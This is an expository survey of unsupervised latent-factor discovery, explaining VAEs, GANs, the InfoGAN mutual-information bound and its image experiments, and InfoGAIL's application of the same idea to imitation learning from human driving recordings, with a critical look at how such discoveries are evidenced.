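# Unsupervised discovery of interpretable latent factors in behavioural data, from InfoGAN to imitation and driving models

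## Generative models, imitation learning and what it means to find a factor

In machine learning, unsupervised discovery of latent factors means finding the main ways that examples in a data set differ, without labels that name those differences. Each difference, such as the slant of a handwritten digit or the caution of a driver, is called a factor of variation. Researchers usually train a model to produce new examples, give it a small extra input called a latent code, and check after training whether changing the code changes the output in a way that a person can name. The idea became established in work on images in 2016, and within a year researchers had applied it to recorded behaviour, especially driving.

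Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, trained a driving model on 80 recordings of a human driving in a racing simulator. The driver overtakes another car in every recording, on the left in some and on the right in others, but the learning algorithm was not told which. The model was also given a code with two possible values. By the end of training, cars passed on the left under one value and on the right under the other, with a few exceptions. *InfoGAIL* builds on earlier work on generative models with hidden variables and on imitation learning, in which a program learns to act from recorded expert behaviour instead of from a reward.

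### Latent variable models

A latent variable is part of a model but absent from the data set, in the definition that Kingma and Welling (2019) give in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*. The side on which a driver overtakes is a good example if nobody wrote it down. A latent variable model treats each example x as the outcome of two steps. The model first draws a latent value z from a fixed distribution p(z), the prior, and then draws x from a distribution p(x|z) that depends on z. With two equally likely sides, the probability of a recording x is

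p(x) = ½ p(x | left) + ½ p(x | right).

If z is continuous, the sum becomes an integral over all its values. Modern models use a neural network for p(x|z), which makes them very flexible, but the integral then usually has no exact solution. This also makes it hard to work out which z produced a given x, because Bayes' rule, p(z|x) = p(z)p(x|z)/p(x), requires dividing by p(x), which is that same integral.

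The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling proposed in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), gets around this with a second network. The encoder q(z|x) takes an example and returns an approximate distribution over the latent values behind it. The decoder p(x|z) goes the other way and turns latent values into examples. Training adjusts both networks to raise a quantity that never exceeds log p(x):

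log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where E is an average over values of z from the encoder. The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild x from its code. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions that equals zero only when they are the same. It keeps the encoder's output close to the prior, so that fresh draws from the prior also decode into plausible examples.

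Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, avoided computing probabilities altogether. Their generative adversarial network (GAN) also has two parts. A generator G turns random noise z into an example G(z). A discriminator D takes an example and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the example came from the real data. The two networks play a game over one quantity:

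min_G max_D V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

The first average is over real examples and the second is over draws of noise. Training alternates between one or more steps that change D to raise V and one step that changes G to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)), so an example that is twice as common in the data as in the generator's output gets a score of 2/3. When the two distributions match, every score is 1/2 and neither G nor D can improve.

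Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) notes that a GAN is also a latent variable model, with the noise z as its latent variable. But a GAN has no encoder, so it offers no ready way to recover the z that produced a given image. Kingma and Welling also describe a trade-off in which GANs produce images of high visual quality but tend to leave out parts of the data, while VAEs spread their samples more widely. In a driving model, this could mean generating only overtaking on the left when the data also include overtaking on the right.

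Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016) point out in *InfoGAN* that a generative model can produce perfect samples while its latent representation is arbitrarily bad. The generator may use its noise in a tangled way, so that no single dimension corresponds to anything a person would recognise. If the experimenter adds a separate code c, the generator may also produce the same distribution of images for every value of c, and the GAN objective does not penalise this. Penalising it requires a measure of how much the output reveals about the code.

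### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is before anyone observes it. For a variable X with possible values x,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

With natural logarithms, the unit of entropy is the nat. A fair coin has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69 nats. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.33 nats, since guessing heads is usually right.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

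I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Suppose that someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and a friend reports the result. If the friend is always right, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information between toss and report is the full 0.69 nats. A friend who errs one time in ten leaves 0.33 nats of uncertainty, so the report carries 0.36. A friend who answers at random conveys nothing, and the mutual information is zero.

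Suppose a latent code takes one of two equally likely values. If the model's output does not depend on the code, the mutual information between them is zero. If an observer could always recover the code from the output, it is log 2, about 0.69 nats. For the ten equally likely code values that Chen and colleagues used on handwritten digits, the maximum is log 10, about 2.30 nats. InfoGAN adds a term to the GAN objective that rewards mutual information between code and image, and InfoGAIL adds a similar term for driving.

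However, mutual information does not measure what a code means. A code that determines which side the car overtakes on and a code that determines whether it brakes early or late can both reach 0.69 nats. Swapping the names of a code's two values does not change the score either. A high score therefore shows that the code makes some recoverable difference, but not which one.

### Learning to act from recordings

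Unlike an image, behaviour unfolds over time, and each action affects what comes next. Researchers usually describe behaviour with a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state, takes an action, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on both. In the overtaking experiment, the state is the camera image and a few readings such as the car's speed, and the action combines steering, acceleration and braking. A policy, written π(a|s), is a rule for choosing an action a in a state s. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and a rollout is a trajectory produced by running a policy in a simulator.

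The simplest way to learn a policy from demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which means collecting pairs of state and action from the expert and training a network to predict the action from the state, as one would train an image classifier. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) dates the method to the late 1980s. One of the method's first applications was ALVINN, which mapped visual input to driving commands.

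The best-known weakness of behavioural cloning is that errors compound. The network learns only from states the expert visited. One wrong action can take the car outside those states, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a policy that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, compared with Tε if the errors were independent.

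*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal argument for why the loss grows with the square of the trajectory length T. If the learner errs with probability ε at each step, its first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it loses all T − t + 1 remaining steps, including step t. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected loss is then about 4.9 steps, compared with 0.1 if errors were independent. Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, which is to run the learned policy, ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches, add the answers to the data and train again. This works only while the expert is available to answer.

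Later theory is less pessimistic about behaviour cloning. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that the number of demonstrations need only grow linearly with the length of the task if the expert is deterministic, the learner uses the logarithmic loss and a single policy for all time steps, and the learner's policy class contains the expert. For experts whose choices are partly random, quadratic growth can still be unavoidable. Behaviour cloning remains a standard tool in robotics. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) report that nearly every recent large-scale robot policy predicts several actions at a time, and they find that this reduces compounding error.

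Mixed demonstrations cause a separate problem, unrelated to the length of the task. Suppose that half of the recordings made behind a slow car show steering ten degrees to the left and half show ten degrees to the right. A network that outputs one angle and minimises squared error will output the average, zero, and the car will drive straight into the one ahead. Each distinct behaviour in such a mixture is called a mode. A policy with an extra input c for the mode, π(a|s, c), can output a different angle for each mode instead of averaging them.

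*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, which applies the GAN idea to policies, with the policy as the generator. In each round, the policy produces rollouts in the simulator, and a discriminator learns to distinguish the state–action pairs in those rollouts from the expert's. The policy receives more reward for pairs that the discriminator rates as more expert-like, and an ordinary reinforcement learning step updates the policy to increase that reward. Because the discriminator rates the policy in states that the policy itself has reached, drifting away from the expert's states lowers the reward, and the policy learns to avoid it.

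Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behaviour cloning never got above 60% of expert performance. Behaviour cloning needed less data on one task, a simple reaching arm. GAIL's main drawback is the amount of simulation it needs. It took about as many interactions with the environment as training the expert from a reward. Like the plain GAN, GAIL contains nothing that would make a policy separate the modes in its data. Even if the policy receives a code c as an extra input, its actions may not depend on c.

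### Three claims about a code

Papers in this field often say that a model has "discovered" a factor. The word can cover three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the code affects the output. One can test this without labels, either by changing the code while holding everything else fixed and looking for a difference in the output, or by estimating the mutual information between the code and the output.

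A stronger claim is that the code matches a factor the experimenter already knows, and testing this requires labels. Li and colleagues knew which side each recorded driver had passed on. They compared this with the code value that their inference network, which guesses the code from behaviour, assigned to each state–action pair. The two agreed for 81.9% of the pairs, where chance would give 50%. This is clearly better than chance, but the percentage makes the result look a little stronger than it is. If the errors fell evenly on both sides, that level of agreement would provide about 0.22 of the 0.69 nats needed to determine the side. For data with several known factors, researchers have devised scores for how disentangled a representation is, meaning how far each dimension varies with one factor and not with the others. Such scores require the true factors, so most of the work on them uses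 synthetic data.

The usual evidence that people can understand the code is a latent traversal, a row of outputs made by changing one dimension of the code while keeping everything else fixed, with a caption in which the researchers say what they see. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) knew of no earlier work that had compared disentanglement scores with human understanding, and they proposed a way to test that understanding directly. A participant sees a target and the model's current output, and adjusts the dimensions of the code until the output is close enough to the target. A participant who understands what each dimension does should get there faster and more reliably than one who is guessing.

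One of these claims can be true without the others. A code might change speed, braking and lane position all at once, which is a large effect but doesn't correspond to any factor people have listed. Another might track a quantity in the car's log almost perfectly but mean nothing to a person watching the video. A viewer might also immediately name a difference that nobody recorded, so there are no labels to check the name against.

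Before 2016, most methods that separated factors avoided part of this difficulty because the experimenter supplied the factors. Some used labels. Others used grouped data, as in *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network* (Kulkarni, Whitney and colleagues, 2015). They trained a VAE on batches of rendered faces in which only one thing varied, such as the angle of the head or the direction of the light. For each batch, they let one chosen part of the code vary and replaced the rest with its average over the batch, so that the chosen part had to account for the change. This worked well, but someone had to know the factors beforehand and sort the images by them. Chen and colleagues name only one earlier method that needed no such help, from *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (Desjardins, Courville and Bengio, 2012). It could separate emotion from identity in photographs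 of faces, but it handled only discrete factors, and the computation it needed grew exponentially with their number.

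## InfoGAN (2016): finding factors in images by maximising mutual information

Kulkarni and colleagues could separate the angle of a face from its lighting because they had sorted their images by these attributes. InfoGAN, which Chen and colleagues introduced a year later, needs neither sorting nor labels. The experimenter chooses how many codes the generator receives and the form of each, such as a choice among ten values or a number between −1 and 1, and training determines what the codes do. InfoGAN adds a term to the GAN objective that is high when another network can recover the code from the generated image.

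### Why a generator can ignore its code

Chen and colleagues split the generator's input into noise, still written z, and a latent code c, so the generator becomes G(z, c). The noise supplies detail that nobody intends to interpret. The code may consist of several variables c₁, …, c_L, each drawn independently from a distribution that the experimenter fixes in advance.

The GAN objective does not penalise a generator that ignores c, because the discriminator receives the image but not c. A generator of handwritten digits can take the digit, slant and stroke entirely from z, so that P_G(x|c) = P_G(x), and still score as well as one that takes the digit from c. A generator that combines c and z by a rule no person could follow can also score as well. OpenAI's blog post *Generative models*, which presented InfoGAN alongside other projects, described the layout of an ordinary GAN's code space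 as "underspecified".

InfoGAN breaks the tie by subtracting mutual information from the quantity that the generator minimises:

min_G max_D V(D, G) − λ I(c; G(z, c)).

V is the usual GAN objective and λ sets the weight of the new term. With this term, a generator that ignores c does worse than one that produces equally realistic images from which c can be inferred.

The two terms also constrain each other. A generator could make its code readable by drawing a small barcode in the corner of every image, but real images have no barcodes, so the discriminator would soon learn to reject them. The generator can do well on both terms only if the code controls some difference that real images also show. This is the main reason to expect a code to match a real factor. But the formula gives equal credit to a code that controls slant, one that controls stroke width, and one that controls a recoverable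 mixture of the two.

### A bound that a network can compute

Mutual information is easy to define here and hard to compute. Writing x for the generated image,

I(c; x) = H(c) − H(c|x).

The experimenter chose the distribution of c, so H(c) is known. The other term, H(c|x), depends on the posterior P(c|x), the probability that each code value produced a given image. Computing this exactly would require considering every noise vector that could have produced the image. Chen and colleagues instead train an inference network, Q(c|x), to approximate the posterior, and use it to compute a lower bound on the mutual information. The technique comes from a 2003 paper by Barber and Agakov.

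The derivation starts by writing the remaining uncertainty as an average:

I(c; x) = H(c) + E_x E_{c′∼P(c|x)} [log P(c′|x)].

Here c′ is a code drawn from the true posterior for image x. To bring in Q, split the logarithm into log [P(c′|x)/Q(c′|x)] + log Q(c′|x). The average of the first piece over c′ is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so

I(c; x) = H(c) + E_x [KL(P(·|x) ‖ Q(·|x))] + E_x E_{c′∼P(c|x)} [log Q(c′|x)].

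This divergence is never negative. Leaving it out can therefore only lower the total:

I(c; x) ≥ H(c) + E_x E_{c′∼P(c|x)} [log Q(c′|x)].

The unknown posterior no longer appears inside the logarithm, but the formula still asks for codes drawn from it. Fortunately, the program already has such codes. It makes every image by drawing c first and then generating x, which gives pairs with the joint distribution P(c)P(x|c). Drawing an image first and then a code from the posterior would give pairs with the distribution P(x)P(c|x). By Bayes' rule these are the same. The code that actually produced an image is thus a valid draw from the posterior for that image, and the program can use it without knowing the posterior. The result is the bound

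L_I(G, Q) = E_{c∼P(c), x∼G(z,c)} [log Q(c|x)] + H(c) ≤ I(c; x).

The gap between the two sides is the average divergence that the derivation left out, so the bound is tight when Q equals the true posterior. For a discrete code there is also a ceiling. The logarithm of a probability is at most zero, so L_I cannot exceed H(c), and neither can the mutual information. If L_I reaches H(c), both have reached their maximum and the bound is tight. InfoGAN's final objective replaces the mutual information with this bound:

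min_{G,Q} max_D V(D, G) − λ L_I(G, Q).

### An example with ten codes

Take a code with ten equally likely values. Its entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Suppose that for every image Q puts a probability of 0.95 on its best guess and spreads the other 0.05 evenly over the remaining nine values, and that the best guess is right 95% of the time. Then

L_I = 2.303 + 0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln (0.05/9) = 2.303 − 0.049 − 0.260 ≈ 1.99 nats.

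If Q instead puts 0.1 on every value, the bound is 2.303 + ln 0.1 = 0.

The bound also penalises overconfidence. If Q makes the same guesses, still right 95% of the time, but assigns each a probability of 0.999, the bound falls to about 1.85. Unlike mutual information, the bound can even be negative: if the images carry no information about the code and Q still puts 0.95 on one value each time, Q is right one time in ten and the bound is about −2.38. A high value therefore shows that the images reveal the code, but a low value may mean either that they reveal little about it or that Q predicts the code poorly from them.

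### One training step

The program that Chen and colleagues released for handwritten digits trains on batches of 128 images. For each image it generates, it draws 62 noise variables, one ten-way code and two continuous codes. The ten-way code is entered as ten numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0, so the generator receives 74 numbers in all. The discriminator then scores 128 real and 128 generated images, and Q estimates the codes behind the generated ones. The first update changes D and Q so that D separates real from generated images better and L_I rises. The second changes G so that D gives its images higher scores and L_I rises again. G and D have opposing objectives, but G and Q are both trained to raise L_I. G does so by making images from which the codes are easier to estimate, and Q by estimating them more accurately.

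The method needs no labels because Q learns only from generated images, and its target is the code used to generate each one. A conference reviewer observed that the approach seems to amount to a GAN with an extra branch that predicts part of the generator's input, and asked Chen and colleagues to describe it that plainly in the paper. Bechberger and Kühnberger (2017), in *Towards Grounding Conceptual Spaces in Neural Representations*, compared the structure to an autoencoder with the code at both ends and the image in the middle, whereas a VAE has the image at both ends.

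Q adds little computation because it shares most of its layers with the discriminator, D. In the digit model, both use the same two convolutional layers and the same layer of 1,024 units. After that, D has a single output, while Q has another layer of 128 units before its outputs. For a ten-way code, Q outputs ten probabilities. For a continuous code, it outputs a normal distribution. The released program fixes the standard deviation of this distribution at one, so raising log Q means reducing the squared error of Q's prediction.

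The weight λ needs more careful tuning for continuous codes than for discrete ones. A ten-way code can contribute at most 2.30 nats of mutual information, and Chen and colleagues found that λ = 1 was sufficient for discrete codes. A continuous code has no such limit, because an image could in principle determine its value to any precision. For continuous codes they typically used a smaller λ, to keep the information term on the same scale as the GAN objective.

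An appendix to the paper relates InfoGAN to the older wake–sleep algorithm, which alternates between training a generative model on real data (the wake phase) and training a recognition network on samples from that model (the sleep phase). InfoGAN's update of Q is exactly the sleep phase, but InfoGAN also updates the generator in that phase, which encourages it to put information about the code into its images.

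### The image experiments

Chen and colleagues tested the method on five data sets and chose a different set of codes for each.

| Data set | Codes | Factors reported |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | one ten-way, two continuous | digit, rotation, width |
| 3D faces (rendered heads) | five continuous | azimuth, elevation, lighting, face width |
| 3D chairs (rendered chairs) | four twenty-way, one continuous | rotation, width |
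| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | four ten-way, two continuous | lighting, neighbouring digits |
| CelebA (200,000 photographs of celebrities) | ten ten-way | azimuth, glasses, hairstyle, emotion |

Azimuth is the left-right direction a head faces, and elevation is the vertical angle of view. The codes in the table follow the main text. The appendix instead lists three twenty-way codes for the chairs and four continuous codes for SVHN, and these counts match the total generator input sizes it gives.

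On MNIST, L_I for the ten-way code rose quickly to its maximum of about 2.30 nats, so Q could recover the code from almost every generated image. Chen and colleagues also trained an ordinary GAN with the same kind of code, and a Q that was trained to predict the code but had no influence on the generator. L_I stayed low, and changing the code made no difference that they could name. They took the low value to mean that the images carried little information about the code, assuming Q was flexible enough to find it.

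A code for ten degrees of slant could also reach 2.30 nats. To test whether this code stood for the digit, Chen and colleagues matched each of its ten values to a digit type and used it to classify MNIST digits. The error rate was 5%, compared with about 90% for random guessing. One error visible in the published images is a 7 in the column for 9s. The 5% measures how often the code's categories disagree with the digits people see, while the 95% in the example above is how often Q recovers the code from a generated image.

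The two continuous codes controlled rotation and width. As the first increased, a digit went from leaning left to leaning right. The generator also adjusted details such as stroke thickness, so that the rotated or stretched digit still looked handwritten. Chen and colleagues trained the model only on code values between −1 and 1, then tried values from −2 to 2. The digits continued to lean and widen recognisably, which suggests that the generator had learned how to vary them beyond the range used in training.

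The results on the other data sets are the best evidence for the method, because nobody had supplied some of the factors it found. For example, no one had grouped the 3D faces by width, but one InfoGAN code changed a face smoothly from wide to narrow. CelebA shows each face in only one pose, yet one code turned the heads in the generated photographs. In SVHN, each digit appears under only one lighting condition, and one code changed the lighting. Another code changed the digits beside the central one, so the generator had separated a house number's central digit from its surroundings.

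Chen and colleagues also argued that a method that finds the conspicuous attributes of a data set should be useful for many later tasks, even though those tasks are unknown during training. Expression, hairstyle and glasses are likely to matter for tasks with faces, whereas it is hard to imagine a natural task that depends on whether the number of red pixels is odd. InfoGAN found conspicuous attributes, both categorical and continuous, with almost no extra computation. In all their experiments, L_I converged faster than the GAN objective. They concluded that the representations were as good as those from earlier methods that used labels.

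### Latent traversals as evidence

That conclusion depends mostly on images. Several of the paper's reviewers pointed out that its only numerical results are the mutual information bound and the 5% error, both on MNIST. The evidence for every other factor in the table is a latent traversal.

A traversal is a controlled experiment on the generator. Only the code under study changes within a row, so it must cause any difference between the images in that row. In the published traversals, each row uses a new random draw of the noise and the other codes. If the heads turn in every row, the code probably controls azimuth across many faces, not just one. A traversal can also reveal a factor that nobody thought to look for, as it did with face width.

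A person names each factor after looking at a handful of images. OpenAI considered it "clear from the five provided examples" that the codes for 3D faces captured interpretable dimensions. One reviewer, who was enthusiastic about the paper, zoomed in on the same images and found that a face's identity sometimes changed along with its azimuth. The heads also seemed to turn mostly towards one side rather than across the whole range. The reviewer asked for a scatter plot of the inferred pose against the true pose, since the rendered faces and chairs appeared to come with true values. The published paper does not include this plot, which would have shown how closely the code followed the pose and over how much of its range.

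For the faces and chairs, Chen and colleagues trained the model five times from different random starts and printed, for each factor, the traversal that most resembled the earlier supervised results. They disclose this and say they did it to allow direct comparison. But because they selected for resemblance, the resemblance in the printed images is weak evidence of what a typical run produces.

The settings also differed between factors. In the appendix, Chen and colleagues list separate learning rates and weights for azimuth, elevation and lighting, and only face width came from the same network as another factor. The four face factors therefore came from fifteen codes, five in each of three networks. For the chairs, the weight on the single continuous code was 10 when it captured rotation and 0.05 when it captured width. Chen and colleagues do not separate the effect of these settings from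 that of the random start. No single network produced all the factors listed for faces or for chairs, and someone had to look at the results to decide which settings to keep for each factor.

For SVHN, the paper shows two factors from a model with at least six codes, and for CelebA it shows four from a model with ten. A reviewer asked to see the remaining codes and wondered whether they were all meaningful. Another asked whether some runs produced entangled codes, and said that if so, the claim to learn interpretable representations without supervision "might be a bit too strong".

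A later replication supports the digit results better than the others. In *InfoGAN and beyond*, a poster from the University of Cambridge, Calvo Ordoñez, Nikolić and Ujváry again found that the bound for the ten-way code rose to 2.3 nats and that an ordinary GAN did not separate the factors. They named their continuous codes thickness and tilt, rather than width and rotation as in the original. Their attempt at CelebA "did not yield expected results". They may have rebuilt the experiment differently, since the official code from Chen and colleagues covers only MNIST. They also tried a Wasserstein GAN, which uses a different measure of the distance between real and generated images. The ten-way code still selected digits, but they captioned the traversal of the continuous code with a question mark.

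The comparison with an ordinary GAN shows that a generator can ignore its code, but not that it needs the information term to use it. Chen and colleagues noted that another network architecture might behave differently, although they had not seen a case. Mukherjee, Asnani and colleagues found one in *ClusterGAN* (2018) by changing the input. They gave an ordinary GAN a ten-way code and noise with a standard deviation of only 0.1, small enough for the code to dominate the input. Each code value still came to generate one particular digit, with no extra loss term. A separate classifier, which was 99.2% accurate on real digits, agreed with that pairing for 97% of the generated images. With so little noise, the generator probably had little besides the code to use for producing different digits. Mukherjee and colleagues nevertheless included an encoder in their full method to recover the code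 from the image, because they expected more complicated data to need it.

Thus only observations support the claim that InfoGAN's codes tend to be interpretable, and later theory showed that the data alone cannot guarantee it. Bechberger and Kühnberger, who hoped to use the codes as dimensions of concepts such as shape, called this tendency "only an empirical observation", though they expected it to hold on other data. A year later, Zhang and Zhu (2018) already listed InfoGAN among explainable models in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*.

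### What the experimenter already knew

InfoGAN uses no labels in training, but the digit experiment still relied on knowledge about the data. Chen and colleagues gave the model a code with ten values, matching the number of digits. A reviewer called this potentially privileged information and asked what would happen with a different number. After training, the researchers used labels to match code values to digits. This is a fair way to measure agreement and does not affect what the model learned, but without labels or a person to look at the images, nobody would know that the code stood for digits or which value stood for which.

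The assumption that all ten values are equally likely matters more. MNIST contains roughly the same number of each digit, so a code in which each value selects one digit can reproduce the data. If 30% of the images were 1s, such a code would make only 10% of the generated images 1s, and the discriminator could detect the shortage. To produce enough 1s, the generator would have to use several code values for them, and some of the rarer digits would have to share a value.

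Ojha, Singh and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Elastic-InfoGAN* using 50 randomly unbalanced versions of MNIST. When the code values had fixed, equal probabilities, several produced the same digit and others produced a mixture of digits. *Effect of The Latent Structure on Clustering with GANs* (2020) also links good clustering to a match between the distributions of the latent variables and the real data.

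Ojha and colleagues first let the model learn the ten probabilities during training. This made a correct match possible, but the model did not reach it consistently. It sometimes grouped the images by rotation instead of by digit, which they acknowledge is also a valid way to group unlabelled images. To favour identity, they added a second loss that trains Q to give similar internal features to an image and its altered copy, and different features to two different images. The experimenter chooses alterations, such as mirror-flipping or cropping, that they believe leave the object's identity unchanged. A flipped photograph of a car shows the same car facing the other way, so this loss steers the code towards the type of car and away from the direction it faces.

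## InfoGAIL (2017): finding distinct manoeuvres in driving demonstrations

InfoGAN produces an image in a single step, but a code for a driving manoeuvre has to shape a whole sequence of actions. Li and colleagues built InfoGAIL by adding InfoGAN's information term to GAIL, which trains a policy against a discriminator.

### From an image generator to a policy

InfoGAIL replaces the generator G(z, c) with a policy π(a|s, c), which receives the current state and the code at every step. The policy has no separate noise input, but it samples each action from a distribution, so two rollouts with the same code still differ.

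Li and colleagues assume that the recordings come from a mixture of expert policies. In this model, a code c is drawn from a prior p(c) at the start of each recording and selects one policy, which controls the car until the recording ends. The experimenter has to know p(c) before training, including the number of code values, but the algorithm has to learn which behaviour goes with which value.

In training, too, the program draws one code per rollout and keeps it fixed throughout. A code is therefore much better suited to features that stay the same during a short clip, such as the side on which a car overtakes, than to features that change from frame to frame, such as the distance to the car ahead.

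A fixed code is a drawback in longer tasks. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2025) notes that methods that use one are unsuitable for an agent whose hidden state changes partway through. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) points out that drawing the code at random also causes problems when the model has to take over from a particular human driver. Kuefler and Kochenderfer designed Burn-InfoGAIL for that case in *Burn-In Demonstrations for Multi-Modal Imitation Learning* (2017).

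### The objective and the training loop

The full objective is

min_{π,Q} max_D E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_{π_E}[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λ₁ L_I(π, Q) − λ₂ H(π).

The first average is over pairs from the policy and the second is over pairs from the expert, π_E. Here D estimates the probability that a pair came from the policy, which reverses the convention of the original GAN, so the policy tries to make D small. H(π) is the entropy of the policy's actions. In the driving experiments the policy's distribution has a fixed spread, so this term is constant and has no effect. L_I is InfoGAN's lower bound with a trajectory τ in place of the image:

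L_I(π, Q) = E[log Q(c|τ)] + H(c) ≤ I(c; τ).

Training repeats five steps:

1. Draw a batch of codes from the prior and run the policy in the simulator with each one.
2. Take equal numbers of state–action pairs from these rollouts and from the expert's recordings.
3. Update D to give higher values to the policy's pairs and lower values to the expert's.
4. Update the inference network Q to give a higher probability to the code behind each of the policy's pairs.
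5. Update the policy so that D rates its pairs as more expert-like and Q can infer the code from them more easily.

The last step differs most from InfoGAN. An image generator can learn directly from Q because the program can calculate how a small change in each weight would change the image and, in turn, Q's output. The program cannot do this through a racing simulator, so Li and colleagues use a reinforcement learning method called trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far a single update can change the policy. In effect, the policy receives a reward of −log D(s, a) + λ₁ log Q(c|s, a) at each step. If Q gives the correct code a probability of 0.9, the second term is about −0.11λ₁, and if Q gives it 0.5, the term is about −0.69λ₁. A car driving under the code for "left" therefore receives a higher reward when its driving makes that code easier to infer.

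As in InfoGAN, Q trains only on generated examples, in this case simulated driving. Li and colleagues later use Q to classify the human recordings. A good result therefore requires the code to correspond to the side and the policy to drive enough like the human for Q's training to carry over.

### Inferring the code from one moment

The bound uses Q(c|τ), which takes an entire trajectory as input. Li and colleagues train Q(c|s, a) instead, because processing whole trajectories of images would take too much computation. An image of 110 × 200 pixels in three colours contains 66,000 numbers, so a clip of 100 frames contains 6.6 million. The state includes a little history in the form of the previous two actions, as well as the car's velocity and damage.

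A single pair can never carry more information about the code than the trajectory it came from, so

I(c; s, a) ≤ I(c; τ).

The bound remains valid, but it now favours factors that are visible at a single moment. Suppose a driver spends 10% of the time changing lanes under one code value and 5% under the other. A long enough recording would identify the code almost with certainty. But a frame that shows only whether the car is changing lanes carries about 0.005 nats of information about the code, out of a possible 0.69, so the information term would barely reward this code.

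*Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) instead uses trajectories, measuring the mutual information between a latent variable and the states the policy visits. A difference in individual actions then counts as a distinct mode only if it changes which states the agent visits.

### Additions for driving from images

Li and colleagues had few recordings, so they initialised the policy by behaviour cloning and gave it image features from a network already trained to classify photographs.

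Li and colleagues also added a reward for behaviour that the experimenter wants regardless of what the demonstrations contain. It enters the objective as −λ₀ η(π), where η(π) is the average of a reward r(s) over the states that the policy visits. In the experiments with a latent code, the car earned a constant reward for every step before a collision or a departure from the road ended the run. The reward was the same whichever side the car overtook on, so the policy could not have learned from it which side to choose. However, when they rewarded collision avoidance too heavily, the car turned repeatedly behind another vehicle to increase friction and slow down.

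Their other main change was to the discriminator. In an ordinary GAN, a discriminator that separates the two sources too easily gives the generator little to learn from. The Wasserstein version replaces the probability with an unrestricted score, and the first two terms of the objective become

E_π[D(s, a)] − E_{π_E}[D(s, a)].

The program clips each of the discriminator's weights to between −0.01 and 0.01 to keep the score from changing too sharply. Clipping would also restrict Q if it shared layers with the discriminator, as it does in InfoGAN, so InfoGAIL uses separate networks.

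### Circles, turns and overtaking

The first test was a toy problem in which a point moves across a plane at constant speed and chooses its direction from its last five positions. Three expert policies each trace a different, slightly irregular circle, and the algorithm receives their paths without labels. Li and colleagues gave behaviour cloning, GAIL and InfoGAIL the same network and the same latent code with three equally likely values. Behaviour cloning drifted away from the circles. GAIL produced circular paths, but its code did not separate them. With InfoGAIL, each code value produced one of the three circles. Li and colleagues matched the colours in their figure to those of the expert paths by hand, because training does not determine which value goes with which circle.

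The driving tests used TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. In the "turn" task, the human driver takes a bend in either the inside or the outside lane, and in the "pass" task, the driver overtakes another car. Both tasks had 80 recordings of 100 frames and a code with two equally likely values. Early in training, the two values produced similar driving, and the car often crashed or left its lane. The paths then separated, and the average distance before a collision increased. For "turn", Li and colleagues also tried a code halfway between the two values, which had never occurred in training. They took the resulting paths as a sign that the policy could generalise to some extent.

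In the "pass" task, a plain GAIL policy overtook on the right and then, once past the other car, swung suddenly to the left. Li and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator, which receives one state–action pair at a time. A policy can match most of the expert's pairs by joining parts of a left-hand and a right-hand pass, even though no human recording contains that manoeuvre. Joining the two is less rewarding when the policy has a fixed latent code that can be inferred from its behaviour.

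To test whether the code matched the manoeuvre, they ran Q on the human recordings. In "turn" it identified the lane for almost every pair. They compared the result for "pass" with other methods:

| Method | Labels used | Accuracy on "pass" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | – | 50% |
| k-means | none | 55.4% |
| PCA | none | 61.7% |
| InfoGAIL | none | 81.9% |
| SVM | side | 85.8% |
| CNN | side | 90.8% |

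K-means groups similar examples, and principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the data vary most. Neither recovered the passing side well, so it was probably not the largest difference between individual state-action pairs. Position on the track or distance to the other car may well differ more. But both change during a clip, and a code that stays fixed for a whole rollout cannot represent those changes. This may be why InfoGAIL, which also used no labels, did so much better.

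The support vector machine (SVM) and the convolutional network (CNN) learned from labelled examples, so their scores suggest how well the side can be predicted from a pair. A pair recorded before the car begins to pull out may give no sign of the side. InfoGAIL came within four percentage points of the SVM but made about twice as many errors as the CNN.

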